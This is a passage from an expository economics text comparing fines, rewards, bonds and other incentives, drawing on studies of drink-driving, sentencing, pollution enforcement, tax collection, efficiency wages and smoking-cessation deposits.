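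The comparison is fair because drivers can't tell whether their reading will be 0.149 or 0.151, but for the same reason it can't show whether the law deters people before they drive. Some drivers above the line may have offended less only because they had no licence. Hansen could not rule this out, but Dušek and Traxler note that the difference appears only when the follow-up runs beyond three years, by which time the suspensions had ended. In Germany, Gehrsitz (2017) found in *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* that losing a licence for a month cut reoffending within a year by 20 per cent.

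If the effect of a fine fades for restaurant owners as it seems to for Finnish and Florida drivers, Becker's approach of fewer checks and higher fines has another drawback. When inspections happen in one month out of five, an owner who has been fined will usually see the inspector again before the effect wears off. When they happen in one month out of fifty, the next visit comes on average more than four years later, and by then even a very large fine has probably stopped affecting how the owner runs the kitchen.

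### Police and prison sentences

Research on crime has mostly compared more police with longer prison sentences and has hardly looked at fines. Nagin's *Deterrence* concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people far better than the severity of the punishment. *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary's (2017) review of the economic research, likewise reports considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

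The best evidence on how police affect crime comes from sudden changes in policing that were not caused by the crime rate. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. When terrorism alerts put more officers around the National Mall in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003, crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols at trouble spots cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

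Nagin thinks that officers deter crime mainly by being present where someone might commit one, so there is nobody to arrest. Arrest also has consequences that no court imposes, such as family disapproval and lost social standing, and these don't depend much on the length of the sentence.

This evidence is about the chance of getting caught. Nagin stresses that it doesn't show whether a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment after arrest would deter anyone. In the basic condition, p covers every step from detection to punishment. The police studies are therefore stronger evidence for sending out more inspectors than for prosecuting more of the owners inspectors catch.

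Researchers have measured the effect of severity by studying what happens at 18, when young people in most American states move from juvenile to adult courts and face much heavier sentences. In one of the studies Nagin reviews, Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in arrests at that age in Florida. In another, Hjalmarsson used a national survey in which young men estimated their chance of going to jail for stealing a car. When they became adults under criminal law, their estimates rose by only 5.2 percentage points on average, and they did not report clearly less crime. Because their beliefs changed so little, we can learn little from this result about how people would react to a penalty they fully understood.

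California's 1994 Three Strikes law set a sentence of 25 years to life for any further felony by someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser offence. The group facing a third strike had about a fifth fewer arrests. Roodman reran the analysis on their data and found that this group had fewer arrests to begin with, an average of 7.57 against 8.53. The later difference was also almost entirely in drug offences, with no apparent effect on violent or property crime.

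Roodman also reanalysed David Abrams's finding that longer sentences for gun crimes reduced gun robberies. After he filled gaps in the crime records and doubled the population they covered, the drop was no longer distinguishable from the existing downward trend. He thinks longer sentences deter almost no crime at present American levels. His more generous reading of the evidence gives an elasticity of −0.1.

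Heavier fines may still deter. The sentencing studies mostly concern sentences that were already long, and Nagin argues that extra years then add little. Short sentences can have more effect. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the threat of a short, imminent jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. Offenders also pay a higher fine soon after the offence, whereas the twentieth year of a prison sentence is two decades away.

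Nor do the studies show how much better certainty is, because few of them measure certainty and severity on the same scale. NIJ calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent". But doubling patrols cut calls about crime by roughly a tenth, and that is close to what doubling a fine would do to repeat speeding in Florida. (The likeness may be an accident. Doubling patrols doesn't double the chance of arrest, and the Florida figure covers only drivers who already had a ticket.)

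### The Italian pardon

The best evidence that severity does matter comes from Italy. On 1 August 2006 it freed almost 22,000 prisoners, more than a third of the total, to relieve overcrowding. The pardon took up to three years off each sentence, but anyone who committed another sufficiently serious crime within five years would have to serve the pardoned time on top of the new sentence.

*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) studies Italy's 2006 collective pardon, which released prisoners early but made them serve the rest of their sentence if they were convicted of another serious crime within five years. If two people had three-year sentences and one had entered prison two years after the other, the later arrival was released with 24 more months suspended. The date of entry was close to chance. Among 25,814 people followed for up to seven months, each extra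 month of suspended time cut the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, so 24 months cut it by nearly 4 points. The elasticity of reoffending with respect to expected punishment is −0.74, several times larger than the figures for Florida fines or long American sentences.

Roodman points out that the person with the shorter remaining sentence in such a comparison had also spent longer in a crowded prison, which may have made them more likely to reoffend. His best guess is still that deterrence explains most of the result. Italy's prisons refilled within a couple of years, yet crime settled below its earlier level, which would be surprising if long stays in prison had greatly increased crime.

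He also doubts whether the result applies elsewhere. The state had just released these people early, and each of them faced a definite number of months back in prison if they reoffended. Few people follow a change in the criminal code so closely, and Finnish drivers evidently didn't follow the one that affected them. Even in Italy, people with relatively long original sentences showed no clear response.

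This result concerns the effect of the threat, though the release itself raised crime. Buonanno and Raphael, who studied the same pardon, estimate that each year a prisoner served prevented 14 to 18 crimes, mainly thefts and robberies.

### Penalties that rise with each offence

The Italian pardon in effect increased the penalty for a second offence, and many legal systems do this on purpose. In Washington State, a first conviction for drink-driving at the ordinary alcohol level carries at least 24 hours in jail, a second at least 30 days and a third at least 90. Drivers just above the basic legal limit of 0.08 were 17 per cent less likely to reoffend than drivers just below it, according to Hansen. But the drivers above the limit had been punished and also faced a heavier penalty next time, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

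Escalating fines seem to have a large effect in American pollution control. Legal caps, bankruptcy law or political pressure may prevent a regulator from imposing heavy fines every time. It can instead impose a small fine for a first violation, giving a plant that has had one accident time to repair the fault, and keep heavy fines for plants that don't repair it. The threat of heavy fines then gives every plant a reason to spend money on equipment, though few ever pay them.

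*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how penalties escalated at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the pressure caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a "high priority violator", a status that brings more inspections and higher fines. When it had another small release in 2012, the fine was double what it had paid for similar releases before. It returned to normal treatment in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

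Blundell and colleagues used seven years of data on American industrial plants, about 2.3 million quarterly observations, to estimate how much plants would spend to avoid fines, inspections and the high-priority label. They calculated that if the regulator ignored plants' past records and total fines stayed the same, the damage from pollution would be 164 per cent higher. Without considering past records, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519 per cent to keep the damage at its present level.

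These figures come from a model, because no regulator has abolished escalation as an experiment. The model assumes that plant operators foresee how their record will affect inspections and fines, and plan their investments accordingly. This is more plausible for oil refineries than for motorists. Fines are also only part of the penalty. A high-priority plant has to meet deadlines for repairs, and during those years the Environmental Protection Agency kept a public watch list of plants that were slow to act, which drew the attention of local politicians and environmental groups.

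## Why a threat can cost less than a promise

Heavy pollution fines can influence even plants that never pay them. Rewards can't influence people as cheaply, because whoever offers them has to pay everyone who earns one.

The difference matters most when the designer can punish only a few people. The city in the restaurant example could fine every owner it caught, but real authorities often lack the staff to do this. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (2023) describes large cities with far more traffic offences than their employees can process. Drivers can settle a minor offence by paying a small, almost automatic fine. Those who ignore it should face a much costlier legal process, but the city can pursue only a few such cases.

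### One punishment for ten owners

Suppose ten restaurant owners would each save 100 by leaving the kitchen dirty. The city can see every kitchen, but its lawyers can take only one owner to court, which would cost that owner 101. If the city used rewards instead, it would have to pay 101 for each clean kitchen, or 1,010 for all ten.

The city numbers the owners from 1 to 10 and announces that it will sue the lowest-numbered owner with a dirty kitchen.

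- Owner 1 knows that a dirty kitchen means a certain lawsuit, whatever the others do. Not cleaning saves 100 and costs 101, so owner 1 cleans.
- Owner 2 can work this out, and so expects to be first in line. Owner 2 cleans too.
- The same reasoning leads owner 3 to clean, and so on down to owner 10.

The city sues nobody and can make the same threat next month. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, prove that when agents are ordered like this, one threat has the same effect as a separate reward for each agent. Their extreme case is a dictator who controls the whole world with one bullet, because nobody wants to be the person he shoots.

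The owners have to know the order. Suppose the city instead picks at random among the dirty kitchens. If nine owners clean, the tenth is certain to be sued, so the tenth cleans too. But if all ten leave their kitchens dirty, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing 101. That average loss of 10.1 is less than the 100 each saves by not cleaning, so nobody has a reason to start. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon describe the same problem in taxation in their theoretical paper *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*. With limited staff, random enforcement deters cheating only if most people pay. Setting enforcement priorities can make high payment the only outcome that rational taxpayers could reach.

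Real people may be less sure of each other. With a loss of 101, owner 2 cleans only if at least 99 per cent certain that owner 1 will. With a heavier penalty, owner 2 would clean even if less certain. If every owner thinks that each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of failing to clean, owner 10 puts the chance that all nine comply at 0.95⁹, or 0.63. A lawsuit would then have to cost owner 10 about 159 to make cleaning worthwhile, which is still much less than 1,010.

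Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tried the idea with a district of Lima, in an experiment on 13,432 property taxpayers. They ranked people by how much money the district could expect to collect for a given enforcement effort, and issued threats in small batches. As people paid, the district used the freed capacity to threaten the next batch. Using a model that combines theory with their data, they estimate that the method would raise revenue by roughly 10 per cent for the same number of collection actions, a modest gain beside the tenfold saving in the restaurant example. With small batches, a taxpayer also has to believe only that the district can act against one batch, and doesn't have to predict what thousands of neighbours will do.

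### Where the threat breaks down

The ten owners could defeat the city by acting together. If they all leave their kitchens dirty, they save 1,000 in total, and the city's one lawsuit takes 101 from owner 1. If they share that loss equally, each pays 10.1 and comes out 89.9 ahead. The other nine would only need to persuade owner 1, who loses just 1 by breaking the rule and might do it for a gift of 2.

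Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that when agents can make such agreements and compensate each other, threats lose their advantage, and the penalties have to add up to as much as the rewards would. They apply the same reasoning to riots. A small police force can control a crowd while each person is afraid to throw the first stone, but once people see a broken window and realize a riot is starting, nearly all of them are safe from arrest. A curfew helps the police by making it harder for people to coordinate.

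A city can also lose the advantage by punishing the group. If it divided the fine of 101 equally among all ten owners whenever any of them broke the rule, an owner who didn't clean would save 100 and lose at most 10.1.

Threats also fail when nobody believes them. The owners only have to believe that the city would sue the first offender, not that it could sue all ten. But even one punishment may cost the enforcer more than it is worth. *Reversible Rewards* (Ben-Shahar and Bradford, 2011) gives the example of an activity that earns the violator $80 and does the enforcer $100 of harm. Each dollar of punishment costs the enforcer $1.50, so cancelling the violator's gain would cost $120. That is more than the harm, which has often already happened. The violator can see this and carries on. A reward of slightly more than $80 would work, and would cost the enforcer less than the $100 of harm it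 prevents.

Ben-Shahar and Bradford propose a cheaper solution that uses the same money for either reward or punishment. The enforcer puts $48 into a fund and can't take it back. If the violator stops, it receives the $48. If it carries on, the enforcer can spend the money only on punishment, and spending $48 costs the violator $32. The violation is worth $80 to the violator, so carrying on leaves it with $48, the same as stopping, and a slightly larger fund is enough to make stopping the better choice. The enforcer has already given up the money, so it loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Ben-Shahar and Bradford think the scheme would be especially useful between countries, where threats of sanctions are rarely credible and rewards often cost too much.

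The ordered threat also works less well when some people can't comply. Suppose cleaning owner 3's kitchen would cost 5,000. Owner 3 leaves it dirty, the city sues, and owners 4 to 10 no longer face a threat. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that the city needs one punishment for every agent who won't comply, plus one more. If it knows who those agents are, it can put them at the end of the list, much as the Lima ranking put the most collectable debts first. If it doesn't, it may need many lawsuits, and it will punish people for something they couldn't help.

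A threat that costs little to repeat is also easy to abuse. A criminal could threaten to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90, collect the money, and return the next day with the same threat. An owner who pays both times has spent $180 to save something worth $100. A reward can't take more from people than it gives them, and Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest think this is one reason the law restricts financial penalties in employment contracts. But the same effect can help weaker parties. When the state offers to pay poor people's legal costs, thousands of them can credibly threaten to go to court, and few of them have to.

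### When the designer doesn't know what to ask for

Suppose it still costs the city 40 to process each reward or fine, and the city checks 200 kitchens a month. If 180 are clean, rewarding them costs 7,200 to process, while fining the other 20 costs 800. If only 60 are clean, rewards cost 2,400 and fines cost 5,600. Following the economist Donald Wittman, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest derive a rule from this: when the two cost the same to process, fines are better if most people will comply, and rewards are better if most won't.

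When most people are expected to break a rule, raising the fine until they stop may be a bad idea even if it would work. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013) explain in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that the designer often doesn't know who can comply at a reasonable cost. They imagine a province of a million people, 100 of whom have valuable information about a criminal organisation. Coming forward would cost each of them $1 million, including protection, and the government doesn't know who they are. It could pay each informant $1 million, or it could fine everyone who offers no information $1 million. Both policies give the 100 the same incentive, but the fine also falls on the 999,900 people who know nothing.

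They find the same pattern in the law. Patents and copyrights reward people who invent and compose, because no government knows who has the talent or what they should produce, and a fine for failing to write a good song would fall on nearly everyone. The law requires ships to save a person in danger at sea if they can do so without serious risk, since the right action is obvious and usually easy. It offers a reward for saving cargo from a sinking ship, because lawmakers can't know in advance which ship should go or which goods are worth the space. Nobody has a duty to look for lost property, but the law punishes people who find it and keep it without following the proper procedure.

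Sometimes few people are able to break a rule. Most people couldn't hack into a bank if they tried, so a reward for not hacking would go mainly to people who had given up nothing. A fine for hacking would cost those people nothing.

Rewards also have an advantage when the designer asks much more of some people than of others. If each of 1,000 visitors to a beach spends $2 on clearing up litter and gets $3 of benefit from a clean beach, a fine for littering leaves everyone better off. But if it is more efficient for one person to do all the work, at a cost of $1,000, a fine for refusing would make that person pay for everyone else's benefit, whereas a wage would compensate them. By the same reasoning, a country that needs nearly all its young men as soldiers can conscript them, while one that needs only a few should pay volunteers. Governments also compensate owners whose land they take for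 a road.

A uniform reward can distort incomes too. Suppose a rule costs ninety people 100 each and ten people 10 each. A reward of 100 for everyone overpays the ten by 900 in total, while a fine leaves the hundred people with 9,100 in uncompensated costs. If ninety people have the low cost and ten have the high one, the reward overpays by 8,100 and the fine leaves only 1,900 uncompensated. A designer who knows each person's cost can adjust the rewards to match. Adjusting the fines would not change the incomes of people who comply, because they don't pay fines.

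De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci think this explains why modern legal systems increasingly use rewards, since people in a specialised economy have more varied skills and costs. The legal scholar Brian Galle attributes the trend to interest groups lobbying for subsidies. Both explanations could be true. Some evidence for the first comes from ancient Rome, where fairness can hardly have been the motive for rewarding slaves. Slave owners mostly used punishment for physical work, but they gave money or even freedom to slaves who ran businesses, whose duties were much harder to specify.

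Fines can also backfire when they single people out. The American Endangered Species Act restricts logging near the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in mature pines, and doesn't compensate the landowners. This gives owners a reason to destroy the habitat the law is meant to protect. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite a study of North Carolina by Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, who found that owners closer to the birds were more likely to cut their trees early.

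### When people can leave

The landowners escaped the rule by no longer growing the trees it covered. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov explain that a higher fine can reduce compliance because people can leave the regulated activity. In the example of the designer who judges wrongly one time in four, a fine of 1 creates an expected loss of 0.25 for someone who complies and 0.75 for someone who breaks the rule. A fine of 2 doubles these losses to 0.5 and 1.5.

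People who gain 1.5 from the activity take part under either fine, so they respond only to the payoff gap, which grows from 0.5 to 1.

People who gain only 0.5 would lose by breaking the rule even at the lower fine, so they either comply or leave. Mistaken fines take half of their gain when the fine is 1 and all of it when the fine is 2. The effect on the total depends on how many people of each kind there are.

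| People in 1,000 who gain 1.5 from taking part | Number who comply, fine of 1 | Number who comply, fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 275 | 100 |
| 300 | 325 | 300 |
| 500 | 375 | 500 |

The higher fine reduces compliance if fewer than a third of people are in the high-benefit group. For small increases in a fine, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov derive a general threshold of (1 − q)/q, where q is the chance that the designer judges correctly. The threshold is a third when q is 0.75 and about one in nineteen when q is 0.95, so the problem is much less likely when checks are accurate. They suggest the problem could arise with laws against housing discrimination, which is difficult to define and prove, because landlords who would never discriminate may leave the business for fear of a mistaken judgment.

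The fall in compliance can happen whether or not the designer also pays rewards, and rewards can themselves backfire by drawing in people who break the rule. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people are in the low-benefit group, and the designer replaces the fine of 1 with a reward of 1. Everyone now takes part. The number who comply rises from 275 to 500, but the number who break the rule rises from 50 to 500, most of them hoping to be rewarded by mistake.

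Combining a fine with a reward works better in this example. If the designer sets the fine at 2 and adds a reward of one-third, people who comply expect to receive 0.25 in rewards, which offsets the extra 0.25 they expect to lose in mistaken fines. The 225 low-benefit people who complied at the lower fine stay, all 100 high-benefit people comply, and nobody breaks the rule. The mistaken fines bring in twice what the rewards cost.

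### Counting everyone's gains and losses

An institution that wants to do the most good overall has to count what people gain from rewards and lose from punishments, as well as its own spending. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, do this with an evolutionary model in which people tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperators pay a small cost to give others a larger benefit. People who don't cooperate avoid that cost, so cooperation tends to die out. The institution can spend money on rewarding cooperators or on punishing the others.

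The efficiency of a reward or punishment is the change in a person's payoff for each unit the institution spends. With an efficiency of 0.5, it costs 2 to reward someone by 1, a net loss to society of 1. It also costs 2 to punish someone by 1, but the person loses 1 as well, so society loses 3. If e_R is the efficiency of rewards and e_P that of punishments, the losses per unit are 1/e_R − 1 and 1/e_P + 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that for every punishment there is a reward with the same effect on behaviour and at least as much total welfare if, and only if,

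**w(1/e_R − 1) ≤ 1/e_P + 1**

The weight w is above 1 because a successful incentive leaves more people to reward than to punish. It depends on population size and is about 1.19 for 100 people. If rewards have an efficiency of 0.3, the left side is 2.78. If punishment has an efficiency of 0.45, the right side is 3.22, so rewards do at least as well. If punishment's efficiency is 0.6 instead, the right side is 2.67, and some punishments do better than rewards. When rewards and punishment are equally efficient, rewards do at least as well if that efficiency is above about 0.09.

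Nguyen and colleagues found this case for punishment only when they set the benefit of cooperating at 25 times its cost. With more ordinary numbers, rewards nearly always did better. However, their model counts whatever a punished person loses as a loss to society, which is true of prison but, as Becker pointed out, not of a fine. Their total also covers only the periods when some people cooperate and others don't, so it leaves out the time when everyone cooperates. During that time a threat costs nothing, but the institution would still have to reward all 100 people.

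## When people cannot pay the fine or will not risk it

The threat of a fine is a cheap incentive only when the people who face it have enough to lose. In the restaurant example, cleaning costs an owner 100 a month and the inspector comes one month in five, so the fine and the reward must total at least 500. If the city can take no more than 150 from any owner, because the owner has no more or because the law sets that limit, a fine alone is too small, as it was for the owner whose till held only 200. The city then has to add a reward of at least 350.

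If the city gives the reward to every owner and takes it back only from those it catches, an owner who cleans receives 350, spends 100 and keeps 250. Economists call this surplus a rent, because it is more than the owner needs to take part. An owner who could lose nothing would keep 400. The rent falls by one for each unit an owner can lose, reaching zero at 400.

The city could also send the inspector more often, still at 50 a visit. With more visits, it would need a smaller combined fine and reward.

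| Chance of inspection in a month | Fine and reward needed | Reward needed if the fine stops at 150 | City's cost per owner, reward withheld only on detection | City's cost per owner, reward paid only after a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 350 | 360 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.67 | 150 | 0 | 33 | 33 |

If the city visits in two months out of three, a fine of 150 is enough and the city pays no rewards. That is the cheapest row whichever way the city pays rewards, so the cap reverses Becker's advice to check rarely and fine heavily. But if each visit cost 400, the city would save money by making fewer visits and paying some rewards.

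### The rent from hidden effort

Unlike an inspector who can see a dirty kitchen, many designers of fines and rewards see only results. The corporation in Rasmusen's example is in this position. Its executive can raise the chance of a good year from 0.5 to 0.9 by working hard, at a personal cost of 10. In *Microeconomics 2*, Ray (2012) calculates what such an agent earns when the designer can't make the agent pay for failure.

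Let E be the cost of effort, and let effort raise the chance of success from s₀ to s₁. The designer pays a base wage w in every case and adds a bonus b after a success. The agent could earn ŵ elsewhere and can walk away from any job that pays less, so the base wage can't fall below ŵ. Making the effort is worthwhile for the agent when

w + s₁b − E ≥ w + s₀b, which means b ≥ E/(s₁ − s₀)

The cheapest contract sets the base wage at ŵ and the bonus at E/(s₁ − s₀). On average the agent collects s₁b in bonuses and spends E on effort, so it ends up better off than at ŵ by

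**s₁E/(s₁ − s₀) − E = s₀E/(s₁ − s₀)**

This is the rent. It equals s₀b, the average bonus a lazy agent would collect, because a diligent agent must do at least as well as a lazy one. The executive's bonus is 25 and a lazy executive would get it half the time, so the rent is 12.5. In the restaurant example, an owner with a dirty kitchen keeps a reward of 500 four times out of five, so the rent for someone with nothing to lose is 400. If the city pays only after the inspector has seen a clean kitchen, an owner with a dirty one never collects, so s₀ and the rent are both zero.

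The corporation has to pay an average of 22.5 for effort that costs the executive 10. When a good year brings in 400, effort adds 160 on average, so the corporation pays for it. If a good year brought in only 40, effort would add 16 on average. That is still more than the 10 it costs the executive, but the corporation would lose 6.5 by paying for it, so it does better to offer a flat wage and go without the effort.

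When an agent can choose how much effort to make, the designer usually asks for some effort but too little. Suppose the agent can choose any chance of success, e, at a cost of 100e², and success is worth 100 to the designer. Their combined gain is largest at e = 0.5, where the project brings in 50 on average and the effort costs 25. An agent who receives a bonus of b for success chooses e = b/200, so reaching 0.5 takes a bonus of 100, which leaves the designer nothing. The designer keeps the most, 12.5 on average, by paying a bonus of 50 and getting e = 0.25. The agent then gains 6.25 on average, so their combined gain is 18.75 instead of 25.

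A larger bonus would induce more effort, but the designer would also have to pay it for the successes that the smaller bonus already produces. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025) derive the same result in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* for a buyer dealing with a seller that has no cash. The buyer asks for less effort than would be efficient to reduce the seller's rent.

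Better information also reduces the rent. Suppose the corporation also gets an auditor's report, which is favourable with probability 0.8 if the executive worked hard and 0.4 if not, whatever the year's profit. If the corporation pays the bonus only after a good year and a favourable report, a hard worker collects it 72 per cent of the time and a lazy one 20 per cent. The bonus falls to 19.2 and the rent from 12.5 to about 3.8. Ray shows that any signal that gives information about effort helps in this way.

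Without a cap on losses, the designer might not have to pay any rent. The economist James Mirrlees showed that when terrible results are much rarer after hard work than after slacking, a designer can combine steady pay with a huge penalty for such a result, at almost no extra cost. Ray objects that real agents can't pay 500 million euros, and that the designer would have to know the exact odds of very unlikely events. Mechanisms devised by the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean have the same weakness. They tie rewards and punishments to a signal correlated with what an agent privately knows, such as the other bids in an auction, and so take the agent's whole surplus. In *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability*, Danau and Vinella (2016) point out that the punishments may be too large for agents with limited liability, and that if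 losses are capped too low, the designer can no longer get the ideal result.

### Money paid in advance

An agent who has some cash can remove the inefficiency by paying in advance. In the example with e, suppose the agent pays the designer 25 at the start and receives a bonus of 100 for success. The agent then chooses e = 0.5 and collects 50 on average, which covers the 25 spent on effort and the 25 paid in advance. The designer keeps 25, the whole gain from the project. Martimort and colleagues find that some sellers in their model can pay in advance because they have low production costs and earn enough on the main contract to cover the payment.

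In Becker and Stigler's 1974 model, a worker posts a bond when hired and forfeits it if the employer catches them breaking the rules. A restaurant owner with 150 can still post only 150, but the bond secures money that the owner might otherwise spend or hide before the city imposes a fine.

Employers ought to find bonds very attractive. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a firm that can ask for a bond of any size. Even without monitoring, the firm will sometimes catch a shirker in the ordinary course of business. If that happens one time in a thousand, and shirking is worth 100 to the worker, a bond of 100,000 deters it. The firm can then pay the going wage and prevent shirking and theft without spending anything on monitoring.

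Real firms monitored their workers closely. In 1983 about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and businesses were spending some $12 billion a year on security. The Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Firms checked every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely. Theft still cost an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

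Dickens and colleagues call this the monitoring puzzle, and they consider several explanations.

Careful monitoring might protect honest workers from losing a large bond by mistake. But workers evidently didn't see it that way, since they strongly opposed computer monitoring even though it was more accurate.

Workers may also lack the cash for a bond. Most have at least some, though, and a firm could take what they have or pay them nothing for the first few weeks, but firms rarely do either.

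Employers might cheat, since a firm that holds a large bond gains by accusing an honest worker. Giving forfeited bonds to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, would not remove the problem, because an employer could still threaten to give the bond away unless the worker accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that employer cheating is the main obstacle to bonds. If it were, large firms with a reputation to protect should be able to pay less than small ones, but they pay more.

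The law is a more plausible explanation. English and American courts won't enforce a contract term that makes someone pay much more than the harm they caused. A bond of 100,000 against a loss of 100 clearly falls under this rule, though courts have usually let employers dismiss a worker who shirks. But few employment cases have been decided on this rule, which would be odd if it often constrained employers.

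Dickens and colleagues suspect that morale matters most. Managers dislike imposing punishments that seem out of proportion, and honest staff may take a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust and work less hard. They infer this mainly from the weakness of the other explanations and from research on fairness at work, and did not test it directly.

A limit on the size of bonds is enough to solve the puzzle, whatever causes it. An employer who, like the city with its cap of 150, can't increase the penalty has to watch more closely, pay more than the going wage, or both.

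### Jobs that are worth keeping

Paying more than the going wage works as an incentive even when a worker has no savings to pay a fine, because the worker can still lose a good job. Shapiro and Stiglitz built a theory of unemployment on this idea in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984).

Suppose shirking is worth e a month to a worker, and the firm catches shirkers at a rate of q a month and fires them. Let X be how much better off the worker is with the job than without it. Shirking brings an expected loss of qX a month, so the worker makes the effort if qX ≥ e, or X ≥ e/q. This is the condition F ≥ G/p with the loss of the job in place of the fine.

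The value of X depends on the wage, w, and on what happens to people who lose their jobs. If unemployment benefit is z, a worker is ahead by w − e − z each month. That advantage lasts until the worker leaves for some other reason, at rate d, or until a dismissed worker would have found another job, at rate a. With future money discounted at rate r, X comes to (w − e − z)/(a + d + r). Putting this into the condition gives the lowest wage that prevents shirking:

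**w ≥ z + e + (a + d + r)e/q**

The last term is the premium the firm pays for discipline. The table shows its size when effort costs 100 a month, q is 0.2, 2 per cent of workers leave each month for other reasons, and the discount rate is 0.5 per cent a month.

| Average time to find a new job | Unemployment rate | Monthly premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 512.50 |
| 5 months | 9% | 112.50 |
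| 10 months | 17% | 62.50 |

If dismissed workers find new jobs quickly, losing a job hardly matters and firms have to pay a large wage premium. When every firm pays it, none pays more than its rivals, but all of them hire fewer people. Unemployment rises until the fear of it stops workers from shirking. Full employment is impossible in this model because everybody would shirk.

The harm falls largely on people who have done nothing wrong. The unemployed would gladly work for less, but firms don't hire them at a lower wage because they know that a worker on that wage would shirk. Higher unemployment benefits make dismissal less painful, so firms have to pay more and they hire fewer people. Firms that find it hard to monitor their staff also pay more, which may be one reason why similar workers earn different wages.

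Critics of this theory asked why firms don't recover the premium by selling jobs, for example by charging an entrance fee or making recruits buy their own training. Dickens and colleagues reply that selling jobs would make recruiting harder and that workers would resent it. They cite a survey in which a substantial majority of households thought it unfair to auction a job to qualified applicants. They also point out that other markets use both upfront payments and better-than-market terms. Bicycle rental firms ask for a deposit, while landlords often charge slightly less than the market rent so that tenants have a reason to stay on good terms.

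An employer can also build up a bond from the worker's own wages, by paying too little at first and more later. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, compare the unpaid part to a trust fund that a dismissed worker loses. They showed that such a fund can't fully replace a bond paid up front, as many economists had thought it could, because the fund is empty on the first day. If a worker gains v a month by shirking and the firm catches shirkers at a monthly rate p, the worker will shirk until the fund reaches v/p.

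Suppose shirking is worth 100 a month to a worker and the firm catches a shirker once in a hundred months on average, so the worker must have 10,000 to lose before the threat of dismissal deters shirking. The worker could earn 1,000 a month elsewhere and will stay for 100 months. If the firm holds back all pay until the end and then pays 100,000, the worker shirks for the first ten months, until 10,000 has built up, and the firm pays about 1,111 for each of the 90 months worked. If it promises 110,000 instead, the worker has 10,000 to lose from the first day and works all 100 months, which costs the firm 1,100 a month.

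So the premium is cheaper, but only by about 1 per cent in this example, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Akerlof and Katz find that if new recruits produce little even when they work, and become productive with time, the firm does better to let them slack while their funds grow. A firm can also start people in jobs that are easy to monitor and move them to more responsible ones later. Their model assumes that employers are honest, but a firm that owes a worker 100,000 on the last day has an incentive to find fault with that worker before then.

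A recent model combines a bond with income worth keeping, for computer networks that pay independent providers to supply services such as data storage or wireless coverage. The network's software holds a deposit from each provider, called a stake, and takes some or all of it when the provider fails an audit. A provider who fails also goes on probation and earns less for a time. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, shows that honest work pays if

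stake lost + present value of rewards lost ≥ gain from cheating ÷ increase in the chance of failing an audit

In one of Qazi's examples, deterring the most tempting kind of cheating takes a total penalty of 20, but the stake can't exceed 10, so lower pay on probation has to supply the rest. Providers need 13.5 per period to stay in the network while on probation, so the network has to pay those in good standing about 24. Honest providers earn about 23.5 on average because they fail one audit in twenty by mistake. By the same formulas, the network could pay everyone a flat 15 if it could take a stake of 20. The cap on the stake therefore raises the average pay of honest providers by more than half.

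The software imposes the penalty automatically, so nobody has to decide whether punishing is worth the trouble. But the threat of probation fails if a provider can leave and come back under a new name, just as the threat of dismissal fails when workers can immediately find new jobs. Rejoining must therefore cost a provider at least as much as it would gain by escaping probation. Qazi's results are theoretical, and he notes that existing networks of this kind have suffered substantial fraud.

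### A deposit that most people refused

People can refuse to join a program that requires them to put up their own money. Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) measured how much this matters in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*. They enrolled 2,538 smokers who were employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their relatives and friends. Some were offered about $800 for quitting for six months. Others were asked to deposit $150, which they would get back along with $650 if they succeeded. The rest received only the usual help, such as advice and, for some, free nicotine replacement.

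Under either offer, someone who succeeds ends up $800 better off than someone who fails, but under the deposit scheme a person who fails loses $150. Of the smokers offered rewards, 90.0 per cent accepted, compared with only 13.7 per cent of those offered the deposit scheme.

| | Usual help | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | – | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Not smoking for six months, everyone in the group | 6.0% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
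| Not smoking for six months, those who accepted | – | 17.1% | 52.3% |

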